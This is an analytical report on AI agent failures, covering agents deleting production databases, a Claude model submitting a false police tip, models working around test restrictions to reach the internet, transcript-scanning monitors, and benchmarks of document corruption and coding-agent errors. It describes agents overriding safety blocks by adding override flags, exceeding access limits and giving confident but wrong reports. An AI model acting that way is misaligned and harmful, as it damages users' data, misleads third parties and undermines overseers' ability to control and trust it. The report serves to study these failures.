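The PocketOS case strongly supports Amazon's argument that a person with the same permissions could have caused the same damage. On 13 April 2026, eleven days before PocketOS lost its database, another Railway customer used the same command to delete the wrong volume. The customer, antjanlaban (2026), reported in *Postgress volume lost* that a database would not start because two volumes were attached in the same place. Deleting one of them seemed a reasonable fix, but the deleted volume held the live data. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour grace period applied only to the dashboard. The reply did not mention disaster backups.

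The customer wrote "I deleted", but the post doesn't rule out that an agent sent the command. Either way, Railway's API would delete a live database if anyone supplied the wrong number, and Railway's staff knew this before the PocketOS incident. Permissions and the API's design explain why one mistake could do so much damage, and why a delay is a good remedy, since it protects customers whoever makes the mistake.

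They don't explain why anyone used the permission to delete a volume. PocketOS's employees could have used that token to delete the production database on any day, but had no reason to. A programmer who found a mismatched credential in staging would probably have fixed it or asked a colleague. Few would have searched unrelated files for a token and used it to delete storage. Abdelwahab similarly argues that a person who runs a command knows why, whereas an agent acts on its interpretation of the task, which can drift.

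This argument rests on a few cases, however, not on a comparison of agents with people. Programmers borrow credentials too, and the customer who lost a volume on 13 April had also tried to fix a technical fault by deleting storage. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, Will Madden (2026) of the database software company Prisma calls such losses failures of tools rather than of agents. Older versions of Prisma's software suggested wiping the database whenever it got into a state they could not handle, and first people and then agents followed the suggestion.

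Madden has a new version to sell, but the company deserves credit for using its own product as the example. The post also describes how agents seem to differ from people in responding to error messages. When a database tool blocks a dangerous command, its error message often includes the option that overrides the block. The message is meant to make a person stop and think, but an agent trying to get the command to finish without an error may simply add the option and run it again.

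Writing an organisation's expected yearly damage as N × q × D helps separate the two explanations. N is the number of tasks in a year, q is the chance that a task leads to a harmful use of some permission, and D is the average damage when that happens. Restricting permissions limits D and also lowers q by making some harmful actions impossible. The agent's behaviour affects q, and its speed and low cost increase N.

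Amazon told the Financial Times that it had seen no evidence that mistakes were more common with AI tools. Outsiders cannot check this without the number of tasks and mistakes with and without these tools. Even if agents are no more likely to make a mistake on each task, the total can rise if they carry out more tasks. Suppose engineers carry out 100,000 tasks a year and delete something vital in one of them. If agents carry out a million tasks at the same error rate, the company should expect ten such deletions. If they are also three times as likely to make the mistake, it should expect thirty.

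Testing could hardly show that an agent is careful enough, since ruling out a failure rate of one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 runs without a failure. An operator can much more easily reduce the damage an error causes, by limiting what access tokens permit, delaying deletions and moving backups elsewhere. Operators therefore have good reason to start with permissions, however much of the blame belongs to the agent.

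Agents' speed matters less than the nine-second deletion suggests. Railway would have deleted the volume just as quickly if a person had sent the same command. But a person would have needed some minutes to find the token, look up the volume and type the request, and could have reconsidered at each step. Once the agent had sent the command, only a delay on Railway's side could have helped. Crane noticed the loss within ten minutes, so the 48-hour grace period that Railway later added would have been long enough. At AWS, the engineers skipped a second person's approval, which is required before a change and so could have prevented the deletion however fast the agent acted, provided that the second person read the request rather than approving it out of habit.

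Amazon's explanation is therefore correct but incomplete, and fixing the misconfigured role is too small a remedy. The fix restores the permissions an engineer is meant to have, which are usually broader than any one task requires. They are safe largely because the engineer has the judgment not to use most of them. An agent that inherits the role gets all of these permissions but may not have the same judgment, so a role that suits an engineer may be too broad for an agent even when it is configured correctly.

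Similar deletions have continued. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1676* (2026) reports that on 28 July 2026 an agent running Claude Opus 5 reset the live database of a developer's personal website, to which the developer had given it access. The agent had told Prisma's software to use the live database as its "shadow" database, a disposable one that the software empties without asking at the start of every run. All 22 tables were lost, though the developer later recovered or rebuilt most of the content. According to Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, this agent stopped and reported the damage on its own, whereas Abdelwahab had written that agents tend to keep going after a mistake. In October, Landymore (2026), in *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*, described a report that an agent had deleted the final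 cut of a Swedish reality series. These cases show that such deletions recur, but not how often. They became public because somebody soon noticed that something was missing, so they reveal little about mistakes that leave a system running.

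## A false police tip that went unnoticed for two months

On 18 July 2026, an AI model from Anthropic sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved murder. Crane noticed within ten minutes that PocketOS's database was gone, but the tip didn't shut down any system or delete anything. The police learned of it 81 days later, when Anthropic told them. The case is one of several in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on 9 October.

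Anthropic both developed and operated the model, so it knew far more about the agent than most operators can. But the action affected an organisation whose systems Anthropic did not monitor.

### Internet access on purpose

Some of Anthropic's tests of its models are supposed to run without an internet connection. In others, the company deliberately gives Claude access to live websites to grade it on real-world tasks, according to Rijo (2026) in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*.

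The October report sorts the unintended actions into four categories. One is submitting a sensitive form on a real website, and the other three involve getting past a limit on what the model could do or access. Anthropic calls most of the behaviour "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping.

US federal, state and local agencies ran some of the websites involved, and Rijo also mentions a university's server. Anthropic left most of the organisations unnamed, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. These are good reasons, but outsiders can't check most of the cases without the names. The police tip is an exception, because the police found it in their site's records and published their own statement.

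### From an example task to a tip

The model was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Anthropic explained in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) that the model's job was to generate example tasks on randomly selected webpages and then perform them. So apparently nobody chose the police site or told the model to fill in the form there.

One of the pages was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, which the police department launched to gather tips about open homicide cases, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). A model that has to think of something a visitor might do on such a site will easily think of submitting a tip.

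Claude filled in the form about one of the murders listed there and said it might have information. Prokerala's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) quotes a sentence from the tip: "I recall seeing someone matching the description in the area." Claude left the name and contact fields blank and submitted the form.

The site stored the tip but marked it as spam and never forwarded it to the police. It is unclear whether a person or an automatic filter marked it. Anthropic notified the police on Wednesday 7 October, and the police then found the tip in the site's records. They made the incident public on Friday, and Anthropic published its report the same day.

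The model needed no credential for any of this because anyone can use the form. In the two deletions, a token or a role allowed more than people expected, whereas here the unexpected authority came with ordinary web access. An agent that can use any public website can order goods, post comments and report a sighting to the police, though people tend to think of browsing as reading.

A harness can separate reading from acting to some extent. Browsers usually fetch pages with GET requests and submit forms with POST requests, so a harness could allow only GET requests. However, many sites use POST for harmless searches, and some badly designed ones change data in response to GET. The rule would therefore block some legitimate tasks and miss some harmful actions, although it would probably have stopped an agent from submitting an ordinary tip form.

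"Persistence" does not obviously explain the tip, because the form was open and the model had no restriction to get around. Fortune mentions another case, in which a model submitted forms on an unnamed government website instead of stopping before submission, apparently going past a limit in its instructions. In Philadelphia, the model seems to have carried out a loosely worded task without accounting for who would receive the result. If so, training models to follow restrictions may do little to prevent a similar mistake on a site that has none.

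### Why nobody noticed

Only some of the reasons the tip went unnoticed are on record. The form clearly accepted the tip, because the police found it among the site's submissions. Claude probably received an ordinary confirmation in return, but this is an inference.

The run probably ended normally too, since submitting the form completed the example task. A grader that checked only whether the model had finished what it set out to do would have counted the false tip as a success. A rejected form might have left an error message for someone to investigate.

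The police have said they didn't know about the incident until Anthropic contacted them. Even if a detective had read the tip, the blank contact fields would have made it hard to contact the sender, and nothing in the quoted wording suggests that software wrote it.

The evidence was therefore split between two organisations. Anthropic presumably had a transcript of what the model did during the run, which would have included the submission but not what happened to it afterwards. The police site had the tip but apparently nothing to show where it came from. The police also had no record that could show whether an anonymous stranger had really seen someone, whereas the supplier in the coffee wholesaler example had its own record of the right price.

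The last reason is that nobody seems to have been looking for this kind of action. By around the start of September, Anthropic had a classifier that could block a model in real time if it tried to escape from a test environment or unexpectedly obtained internet access. But Haiku was using access that its test was supposed to provide, so the classifier probably would not have blocked the tip even if it had been running in July.

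A monitor would have more trouble recognising a false tip than an escape, because filling in a form is normal work for an agent that uses websites. To see the harm, the monitor has to work out that the site is real, that people may act on the tip, and that the model saw nobody in the area.

### Searching 481 million transcripts

Most of the cases in the October report came from a review that began in July. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the review's earlier stages, which were about break-ins rather than forms. The company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests in which Claude might have had internet access, and found the three incidents it reported on 30 July. In August, while preparing material for METR, an independent evaluator, Anthropic discovered that the scan had missed a set of transcripts, and found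 a fourth incident from January.

The company then widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts, including many from tests unrelated to cybersecurity. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those in the second stage. By 9 September it had found the same four incidents and no others as severe. According to Rijo, Anthropic began looking for less serious cases only after this.

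The transcript of the police tip may have been among the 481 million. If so, the search could have worked as intended and still passed over it, because a false tip is less severe than breaking into someone's systems.

Looking for the worst cases first is practical because it usually produces fewer false alarms for people to check. If the reviewing model wrongly flags one harmless transcript in a thousand, a review of 9.2 million transcripts will produce about 9,200 false alarms. A search for subtler problems will usually produce more, since the difference between harmful and normal behaviour is smaller. The drawback is that reviewers tend to find minor harm to outsiders last.

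Anthropic has not published how many incidents it found, how many transcripts it reviewed for the October report or what share of runs contained such behaviour, so nobody outside the company can tell whether the behaviour is rare or common. The "4" in Rijo's title counts categories, each of which may contain several incidents. Anthropic is still searching lower-risk transcripts, its internal use of Claude and the environments in which it trains models by trial and error, and it plans to report what it finds.

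OpenAI has also had to reconstruct its agents' actions long afterwards. The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip* (2026) links to reports that OpenAI had alerted more than 100 groups to unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data to find the full extent of it.

### Little damage and a long delay

Anthropic judged that the cases it had identified so far had "minimal real-world impact" and were significantly less severe than the earlier break-ins. The evidence supports this for the police tip. No detective received the tip, and the sentence quoted from it does not identify anyone. *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (Mitchell, 2026) cites a report by the technology site Engadget that the tip did not seem to divert police resources.

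The police were angry anyway. They said in a statement that unsolved cases involve real victims and grieving families, and that technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. Landymore (2026) reports in *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* that they also considered the delay in detecting the tip and telling them about it unacceptable.

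Both views can be right, because Anthropic was describing the damage that occurred, while the police were also concerned about what could have occurred. Only a spam check at the receiving end, which the company did not control, kept the tip from detectives. If such a check stops nine out of ten invented tips, a single tip will probably do no harm, but an agent that sends a hundred will put about ten in front of investigators.

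If the tip had got through, detectives could have spent up to 81 days looking for a person who did not exist, or doubting a genuine witness who contradicted it. A prompt warning would have let them discard the tip. Anthropic could not know in July that the site would treat the tip as spam, so the harmless outcome does little to excuse the delay.

Most of the delay seems to have come before Anthropic knew about the tip. Mitchell cites TechCrunch's report that the company discovered it more than two months after the submission, so after 18 September. If that is correct, at least 62 of the 81 days passed before the discovery, and at most 19 between it and the notice to the police. A rule requiring companies to notify affected parties within a day or two of discovery would have shortened only the later delay, and better monitoring would have been needed to shorten the earlier one.

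Anthropic's judgement about the other cases is harder to assess, because the public can't check for damage at organisations it cannot identify. The company has notified each government agency involved and briefed the White House, and the agencies can check their own records. The Business Times reports that the disclosures prompted the Trump administration to warn AI companies to secure their systems.

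### Testing without the live internet

Anthropic has switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it has confirmed that its new monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. It is also changing how it trains its models. The suspension is the stronger protection for people who run outside websites, because it works even if the model still behaves badly and the monitoring misses it.

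According to Rijo, Anthropic says the new tools blocked every case in the report. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because the company already knew about these cases when it tested the tools. The number of cases also matters, since tools that blocked 30 out of 30 representative cases could still miss about one in ten. The cases that an earlier search found are also likely to be easier to detect than the ones it missed.

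The suspension makes the tests less realistic. Live websites change their layout, load slowly, return unexpected errors and contain material that no tester would think of including. Anthropic can test Claude on saved or simulated sites instead, but a good score there is weaker evidence of how well the model will cope with the real web. The model may also recognise a simulated site and behave differently on it.

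A copy of the police site would work well for testing this mistake, though. It could record whether a model submits an invented sighting, and nobody would receive the tip. But it is hard to decide what counts as a mistake in a simulation, where a false tip does no harm. If training rewards a model for completing any form it finds on imitation sites, it may learn to do the same on real ones. In the four break-ins, Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, but the systems it entered were real. A safer test would penalise the false tip whether or not the site is real.

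The suspension does not cover customers, whose agents continue to use live websites. *Anthropic не може надійно контролювати своїх агентів на базі штучного інтелекту* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's report, says Anthropic acknowledged that its alignment training, meant to make models behave as intended, is not yet sufficient for skills such as searching and using a computer. Businesses want agents largely for these skills.

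Few customers could search millions of transcripts after an incident, but most have far fewer. A business whose agent sends 40 forms a day to outside websites could have an employee read a daily list of the recipients and what the agent told them. An employee who read the list would notice an invented witness statement to the police, but might miss a wrong date in an otherwise normal order.

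## Documents edited twenty times by a model

A wrong amount in a long ledger is harder to notice than an invented witness statement. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, Microsoft Research, April 2026) measures how much of a document survives when a language model edits it repeatedly and nobody checks the result. Its test, DELEGATE-52, covers 52 fields of work, from accounting to music notation.

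### An edit and its inverse

Damage from editing is hard to measure because a good edit also changes the document. Testers normally compare the result with a correct edited version, which an expert has to write for every task. Laban and colleagues avoided this by using only edits that can be exactly reversed. A model receives a document and an instruction, and produces an edited version. In a new session, with no record of the first, it receives the edited version and the opposite instruction. If it carries out both instructions correctly, the original comes back, so any difference in content is damage. Each round trip counts as two interactions.

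One of the documents is a ledger from Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. The model is told first to split the ledger into separate files by expense category, and then to merge the files back into one ledger in date order. Suppose the original lists a payment of $84.50 for pizza, and the model writes $48.50 when it creates the food file. The merge copies the wrong amount into the new ledger, and comparing that ledger with the original reveals the error.

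This test does not detect some errors. If the model puts the pizza entry in the travel file but doesn't change the entry, merging the files returns it to its proper place and the score does not fall. Anyone who used the travel file before the merge would have had the wrong figures. A good score therefore shows that the content survived, but some of the edits may still have been wrong.

The next round trip starts from the merged ledger, not the original, and uses another pair of instructions, such as converting the amounts to euros and back. If the ledger now lists the pizza at $48.50, the model converts $48.50, because it receives no other amount. Ten round trips in a row make 20 interactions. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so some pairs repeat.

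A separate program for each field scores the document by converting it into structured data and comparing this with the original. In a recipe, the ingredients and the steps count for 40% each and the tips for 20%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g lowers the score, but writing 0.2 kg instead of 200 g does not. The researchers checked these programs by deleting parts of documents and confirming that the score fell at least in proportion to the amount deleted.

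The benchmark has 310 work environments. Each contains a real document, several pairs of instructions and some irrelevant files on a related topic, which the model has to ignore. The documents are 2,000 to 5,000 tokens long. A token is a piece of text that averages about three quarters of an English word. The researchers tested 19 models from six developers.

### How much the documents lost

All 19 models damaged the documents, losing half of the content on average over 20 interactions. The three best models lost about a quarter. One of them, Claude Opus 4.6, was also the model in the agent that deleted PocketOS's database. The table shows how much content six of the models preserved and how many of their runs included a sudden large loss.

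| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs that lost 10 points or more in a single round trip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% | 38% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% | 50% |
| GPT 5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% | 55% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1% | 73.3% | 64.1% | 61% |
| GPT 5 | 91.5% | 62.1% | 48.3% | 72% |
| GPT 4o | 45.6% | 18.8% | 14.7% | 96% |

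Python code was the main exception. Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98% after 20 interactions. In Python, 17 of the 19 models met this standard. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in only 11 of the 52 fields. Models generally did better with code and repetitive, structured documents than with ordinary prose. One likely reason is that developers can train a model on code by running its output and rewarding what works, which is much harder with an earnings statement.

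Most of the evidence on how people come to trust agents concerns programming, the kind of work where models damage files least. Experienced users of Claude Code have learned what to expect from it in that work. Their confidence may be justified there but still mislead a colleague in the accounts department.

Longer documents lost more of their content. In a test across five fields, GPT 5.4 edited versions of the same documents that ranged from about 1,000 to 10,000 tokens. After 20 interactions, it had preserved 91.4% of the content in the shortest versions and 59.9% in the longest. The gap was much smaller after two interactions, at 97.3% against 90.1%.

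Irrelevant files had a similar delayed effect. Removing them improved GPT 5.4's score by 0.4 points after the first round trip but 6.3 points after the tenth. An office that tests an agent on one short file in an otherwise empty folder leaves out long files and irrelevant ones, both of which cause more errors as edits accumulate.

### A few large losses

In individual runs, most round trips returned the document almost intact, and then a single one lowered the score by 10, 20 or 30 points. The average scores don't show this pattern, because they fall smoothly, as if each edit did a little damage. Round trips that lowered the score by at least 10 points caused 81% of all the damage GPT 5.4 did, and between 83% and 97% for the other models.

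By the end, 55% of GPT 5.4's runs had had at least one such large loss. These losses lowered scores by an average of 26.4 points across all runs, or about 48 points in the runs that had them. Smaller losses lowered scores by only about 6 points per run. The average score of 71.5% therefore combines two very different groups: documents that survived fairly well and documents that lost around half of their content.

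Stronger models had large losses less often and later. The first round trip lowered the score by at least 10 points in 6.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's runs, 14% of GPT 5.4's and 77% of GPT 4o's. Stronger models were not noticeably better at avoiding small errors.

A short trial is misleading when errors are rare and large. Someone who tries GPT 5.4 on one document for one round trip has an 86% chance of seeing no large loss, but over ten round trips the chance falls to 45%. A short trial can also lead someone to pick the wrong model. GPT 5 and Kimi K2.5 were nearly tied after two interactions, but Kimi K2.5 had preserved 16 points more after 20.

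Large losses should be easier to catch than small ones. If someone had detected and reversed every loss of 10 points or more, GPT 5.4's average loss might have been closer to 6 points than to 30. But the scoring program could recognise these losses by comparing the document with the original, which it was supposed to match. In ordinary work the document is supposed to change, so checking it requires knowing which parts should stay the same. For example, splitting a ledger should not change the number of entries or the sum of all amounts, and a simple program can compare both before and after the edit.

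### Deleted and corrupted content

Such a program would miss some of the errors that the best models make. Laban and colleagues divided the damage into deletion, where content disappears, and corruption, where it is still there but wrong. They counted the missing content as deletion and attributed the rest of the lost score to corruption. If a ledger of 200 entries comes back with 190 and scores 80%, five of the 20 lost points count as deletion, because 5% of the entries are missing, and the other 15 count as corruption.

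Deletion made up 70% to 73% of the damage for GPT 4o and GPT 5 Nano, two of the weakest models, and 22% to 27% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This method relies on counting entries, so it misses a deletion when a model drops one entry and duplicates another. The researchers also labelled individual failures by type, and here the models differed much less, with deletion accounting for 28% to 43% of failures. Weak models may differ mainly in how much they delete at once, rather than how often they delete. By both methods, the best models mostly corrupt content rather than delete it.

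A missing entry shortens the ledger and changes its total. A wrong amount changes the total but not the length. If the model puts the pizza in the wrong category, the length and total are still right, and only the totals for the two categories are wrong. If it gets the date wrong within the same month, even the monthly category totals are right, so someone has to compare the entry with the receipt or an earlier version of the ledger to find the error.

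A simple attempt to detect the damage with another model worked poorly. The researchers had GPT 5.4 rate how closely damaged documents matched the originals in meaning. When the two were of similar length, its ratings explained less than a quarter of the variation in the scoring programs' results. It tended to give high ratings to documents that looked like the original but contained serious errors. A model asked to list every difference, rather than give one overall rating, might do better.

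An agent's own report may not reveal its errors either. *OfficePrism* (2026), a benchmark of office tasks, describes how Claude Code, running on the model Kimi K3, had to look up when three employees' contracts expired and file an alert listing those that ended before 31 December 2025. It found all three dates, corrected an input that the system had rejected, and created the alert. Its answer was fluent and confident, but what it had written to the database was wrong, which only a check of the database could reveal.

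### Where the simple formula goes wrong

If each round trip preserved the same share p of the remaining content, the share left after n round trips would be p^n, the same formula that gives the chance that n independent steps all succeed. GPT 5.4 preserved 94.3% after one round trip, so the formula predicts about 56% after ten. It actually preserved 71.5%, and all 19 models preserved more than their first round trip would predict. In a longer experiment with 50 round trips, GPT 5.4 preserved 59%, while the formula predicts about 5%.

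Repetition explains part of the gap. Most documents have fewer than ten pairs of instructions, so a model in its eighth or ninth round trip is often repeating an edit it has already made. Laban and colleagues tested the effect of repetition on a smaller set of documents. GPT 5.4 preserved 87.1% of the content when it repeated a single pair of instructions ten times, and 66.9% when the pairs varied. New kinds of edit cause most of the loss, so the researchers expect that scores in the main experiment would have been lower with ten different pairs.

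However, repetition cannot be the whole explanation. Almost every edit in the first five round trips is new, and GPT 5.4 still preserved 79%, more than the 75% the formula predicts.

Another reason is that some documents are much harder than others. If a model preserved everything in half of its documents and 88.6% per round trip in the other half, its average after one round trip would be 94.3%, the same as GPT 5.4's. After ten, the easy documents would still be at 100% and the hard ones at about 30%, for an average of 65%. The formula gives 56% because it treats every document as average.

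The large losses cluster in the same way. In the first round trip, 14% of GPT 5.4's runs had one. If every later round trip had carried the same independent risk, 78% of runs would have had at least one by the tenth. The actual figure was 55%.

Some round trips must also have raised the score, because GPT 5.4's individual losses add up to 32.7 points per run but its net loss was 28.5. For instance, a later edit might have repaired formatting that the scoring program could not read.

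The formula can overestimate how much a model preserves, so it is not a safe lower limit. After three round trips it predicts 77% for GPT 5, which had preserved only 72%. An operator who used the first result to estimate the damage a few edits later would have underestimated it, although the same method would have overestimated the damage over a long run.

### Better tools, checks and newer models

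The most contested result is that all four GPT models tested with tools did worse than without them. In the main experiment, the model had to write out the complete edited document. The researchers also gave these four a basic harness that let them read, write and delete files and run Python programs. After 20 interactions, their scores were on average 6 points lower with the harness. GPT 5.4 scored 68.3% with it and 71.5% without it.

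In the Hacker News discussion *LLMs corrupt your documents when you delegate*, the programmer Simon Willison objected that reading and then writing a whole file only repeats the risky step. Modern programming agents have commands that replace or insert one passage and leave the rest of the file unchanged. The researchers had already said that their harness was not state of the art.

Willison's objection is strong for small changes, since an agent that corrects one name with a replacement command cannot accidentally alter the other 199 entries. It is weaker for an edit like splitting the ledger, where every entry has to move. Doing that safely requires a program that copies the entries without retyping them, and the models could have written one. GPT 5.4 relied on code alone in 45% of the tasks and wrote the files out itself in 49%. The experiment therefore shows that access to tools does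 not guarantee safe editing, but it provides little evidence about what a well-designed editor could achieve. *The Horizon Gap* identifies the field's most consequential open measurement problem as separating a model's own competence from what its harness compensates for.

The main experiment still resembles how many people work. Someone who pastes a document into a chatbot, asks for a change and copies the answer back is relying on the model to reproduce every line.

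Few people would split a ledger and merge it again several times, and many real edits are smaller than those in the test. But the test is easier than office work in other ways, because the documents are short and the instructions are precise. In about one step in six, the model attempted only part of the edit, which is probably easier to reverse than the whole, so some scores may be too high. The study also didn't compare the model with people, who would surely make mistakes too if they retyped a ledger 20 times.

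After the paper attracted wide attention, Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* described DELEGATE-52 as a stress test that does not measure whether a model completes its task. Laban told IT Brew for *What does that mean for the IT pros building agents?* that the results "do not reflect business outcomes or user satisfaction". Microsoft Research added that commercial systems can reduce the damage with repeated checks and specialised tools. This is plausible, but Microsoft sells such systems, and the note gives no figures for how much damage they prevent.

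*FinBalance* (2026) tests whether models can read several business documents and produce bookkeeping entries and a balance sheet from them. As a check, an ordinary accounting program then calculated the differences in the balance sheet and returned them to the model. The share of balance sheets that were exactly right rose by 30 to 33 points in three model families, but smaller models became 13 to 52 points worse at identifying inconsistencies in the documents. An operator who looked only at the balance sheets would have missed this decline.

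Another approach is to check an edit before it takes effect. *RevGuard* (2026), which cites DELEGATE-52, uses contracts that authorise a change to a particular version of a set of files. For the Hack Club ledger, a similar rule could let an agent move entries between files but reject any change to an amount. This would have blocked the edit that lowered the recorded price of the pizza. A contract for converting the ledger to euros would need a different rule, because every amount should change.

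The models in the study improved quickly. The November 2024 version of GPT 4o preserved 14.7% of the content, and GPT 5.4, from March 2026, preserved 71.5%. The loss fell by two thirds in those 16 months, from about 85 points to 28.5, although GPT 5 did slightly worse than GPT 4.1, which was four months older. Developers have released several generations of models since the study, and current models probably preserve more than GPT 5.4 did. Even if they have cut the loss by another two thirds, they still lose nearly 10 points over 20 interactions.

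A larger proportion of better models' errors may also be hard to see. *MBABench-2.0* (2026) had agents build financial spreadsheets. In the failed attempts by Claude and GPT agents, 85% of the errors came from misreading the task or poor professional judgement, and only 13% from building or delivering the spreadsheet. For the weaker agents, the figures were 52% and 47%. The stronger agents made far fewer building errors, but they did not misread the task less often. Some agents built spreadsheets that paid employees their full monthly salary twice a month, an error that is hard to see because the file opens normally and its sums add up.

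### Keeping a firm's books month after month

DELEGATE-52 puts the same document through repeated round trips of edits, whereas bookkeeping adds new transactions every month and carries the old balances forward. If an agent records a £500 payment twice in January, only January's expenses are wrong, but the bank balance in the books stays £500 too low until someone corrects it.

According to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*, the New York company Penrose tested popular models by having them close the monthly books of a real software company, using a year of its financial data. Penrose compared their balances with those of a human accountant. The strongest models were typically within 1% after the first month, but their results got worse as the year went on.

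A manager who tried one of these models for a month would have had good reason to keep it. Even that first month's result needs care, because 1% of a $2 million balance is $20,000. The test covered only one company, so it cannot show how typical the decline is. Later months might also have been harder for reasons unrelated to earlier errors. The test is still closer to real delegation than the round trips are, because it uses work an accountant would do and the errors stay in the books.

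Newer results mostly concern separate tasks. In *The 2026 Accounting AI Benchmark* (2026), from the software vendor DualEntry, Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 80.2% and GPT-6.2 Astra 78.2% on 101 accounting tasks. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) used 160 tasks written by accounting and bookkeeping experts and found much lower scores. The best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4% of the grading criteria on average, and no model passed more than 2.6% of the tasks in all eight attempts. Models with these scores could make many errors in the first month, but the scores do not show whether a model would notice and correct them in the second.

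An agent can also lose track of a company's finances without damaging any records. *Can LLM Agents Be CFOs?* (2026) describes a simulation in which a model makes a company's financial decisions month by month. In one run, GPT 5.4 requested information only 11 times in the first 26 months, and not at all in 15 of them. It never opened the financial documents. In month 27 it again checked nothing and gave the previous month's cash figure, $37.4 million, as the current one. The company actually had $34.4 million, about $6 million less than three months earlier.

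GPT 5.4 concluded that the company was in no danger, and with that much cash the mistake may not have mattered yet. But nothing in the run forced it to check again, so it could have kept using old figures while the balance fell. The harness could have prevented this error by automatically adding the current bank balance to the model's input at the start of each month.

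## When coding agents go wrong and when it shows

A ledger that has lost a quarter of its content has clearly gone wrong, but the loss doesn't show when. In *Failure as a Process*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) examined recordings of programming agents to find the step that decided each failed run and the first step at which anyone could have noticed the problem. The agents worked on the command line, typing commands and receiving text in reply. Their tasks came from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark whose automated tests check the computer's final state but not how the agent reached it.

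The study combined seven models with three harnesses and kept 89 tasks with recordings of nearly all 21 combinations. Of the resulting 1,794 runs, 610 succeeded and 1,184 failed. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run. Two people then independently read the whole run, checked the draft and settled the final labels. They agreed closely, although starting from the same draft probably helped.

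### Three moments in a failed run

Each step consists of one piece of reasoning and one action. The annotators marked three moments in every failed run, if all three occurred:

| Moment | Definition | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| Decisive error | The error that, in hindsight, determined that the run would fail | 7 |
| Lock-in | The point after which the annotators saw no correct recovery | about 12 |
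| First visible sign | The first output, such as an error message, that reveals the problem | about 16 |

The decisive error may not be the agent's first. A visible sign of trouble can appear before the failure is locked in, and some runs never show one. The median failed run had 27 steps, and agents typically made the decisive error about a quarter of the way through.

Zhao and colleagues measured how many steps an agent had to recover in each run, between going wrong and locking in, and found a median of one. The medians in the table, step 7 for the error and step 12 for lock-in, are five steps apart, but the difference between two medians is not the same as the median difference. Suppose three runs go wrong at steps 2, 7 and 14, and lock in at steps 12, 8 and 14. The median error is at step 7 and the median lock-in at step 12, but the gaps are 10, 1 and 0 steps, so the median gap is one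 step.

Of the failed runs, 39% became unrecoverable at the decisive error, while 44% left at least three steps for recovery and a fifth left more than ten. Anyone trying to intervene would therefore have to react at once in many runs, but would have a real chance in others. The reported delay between the decisive error and the first visible sign is about ten steps. That figure comes from comparing medians, so the typical delay within a run could be quite different.

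### A website in the wrong place

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a Git repository, a folder whose changes Git tracks. At step 2, the agent ran a command to find the repository and move into it. The command printed nothing and left the agent in the folder where it started. A successful change of directory also prints nothing, so the agent carried on as if it had moved.

The command probably produced no error because of how the agent wrote it. If the search finds no repository, the command turns the empty result into a dot, which stands for the current folder. The computer then stays in that folder and reports no error because the instruction, like the wholesaler's misread date, was wrong but valid.

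The annotators placed lock-in at step 6, when the agent started setting up the site and ran two Git commands. The published trace shows no output from these commands, even though Git normally prints an error when run outside a repository. If the trace leaves out that error, the agent had a warning much earlier than the study reports.

From step 7 to step 22, the agent wrote the website's pages in the wrong folder, and no error message appeared. At step 23 it tried to add them to the repository, and Git returned the error "fatal: not a git repository". This was 21 steps after the decisive error and 17 after lock-in. A person who read the message could still have moved the finished pages to the right folder, so lock-in describes only what the agent went on to do.

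### Acting on a false premise

The agent in this example could have found out where it was by running a single short command that prints the current folder. Zhao and colleagues found that in 57.9% of decisive errors, the agent likewise had the information it needed, or could easily get it, but misused or ignored it. The first three rows of the table cover these errors.

| Cause of the decisive error | Share of failed runs |
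|---|---|
| Acting on an unverified assumption (a false premise) | 30.7% |
| Ignoring or forgetting a stated requirement | 14.9% |
| Misreading output, ignoring contrary evidence or skipping a basic check | 12.2% |
| Lacking knowledge of the subject or tool | 24.0% |
| Choosing a reasonable approach but carrying it out badly | 8.8% |
| Outside obstacles and other causes | 9.4% |

The group was the largest in all 21 combinations of model and harness, with shares between 44% and 80%.

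Another run shows how an agent can hold on to a false premise despite evidence against it. Gemini 2.5 Pro had to create a shared folder at a particular address. It tried using sudo, a program that runs commands with administrator rights, and got the message "sudo: not found". The message meant only that sudo was missing, but the agent concluded that it lacked permission.

Its next command was to create the folder and, if that worked, use sudo to create a group of users. It returned the same message. The computer runs the second part only if the first succeeds, so the folder must have existed by then. But the agent created a different folder in its home directory, set the access rules there and checked them. The rules were correct but applied to the wrong folder. The home directory belonged to the administrator account, so the agent apparently had full rights all along.

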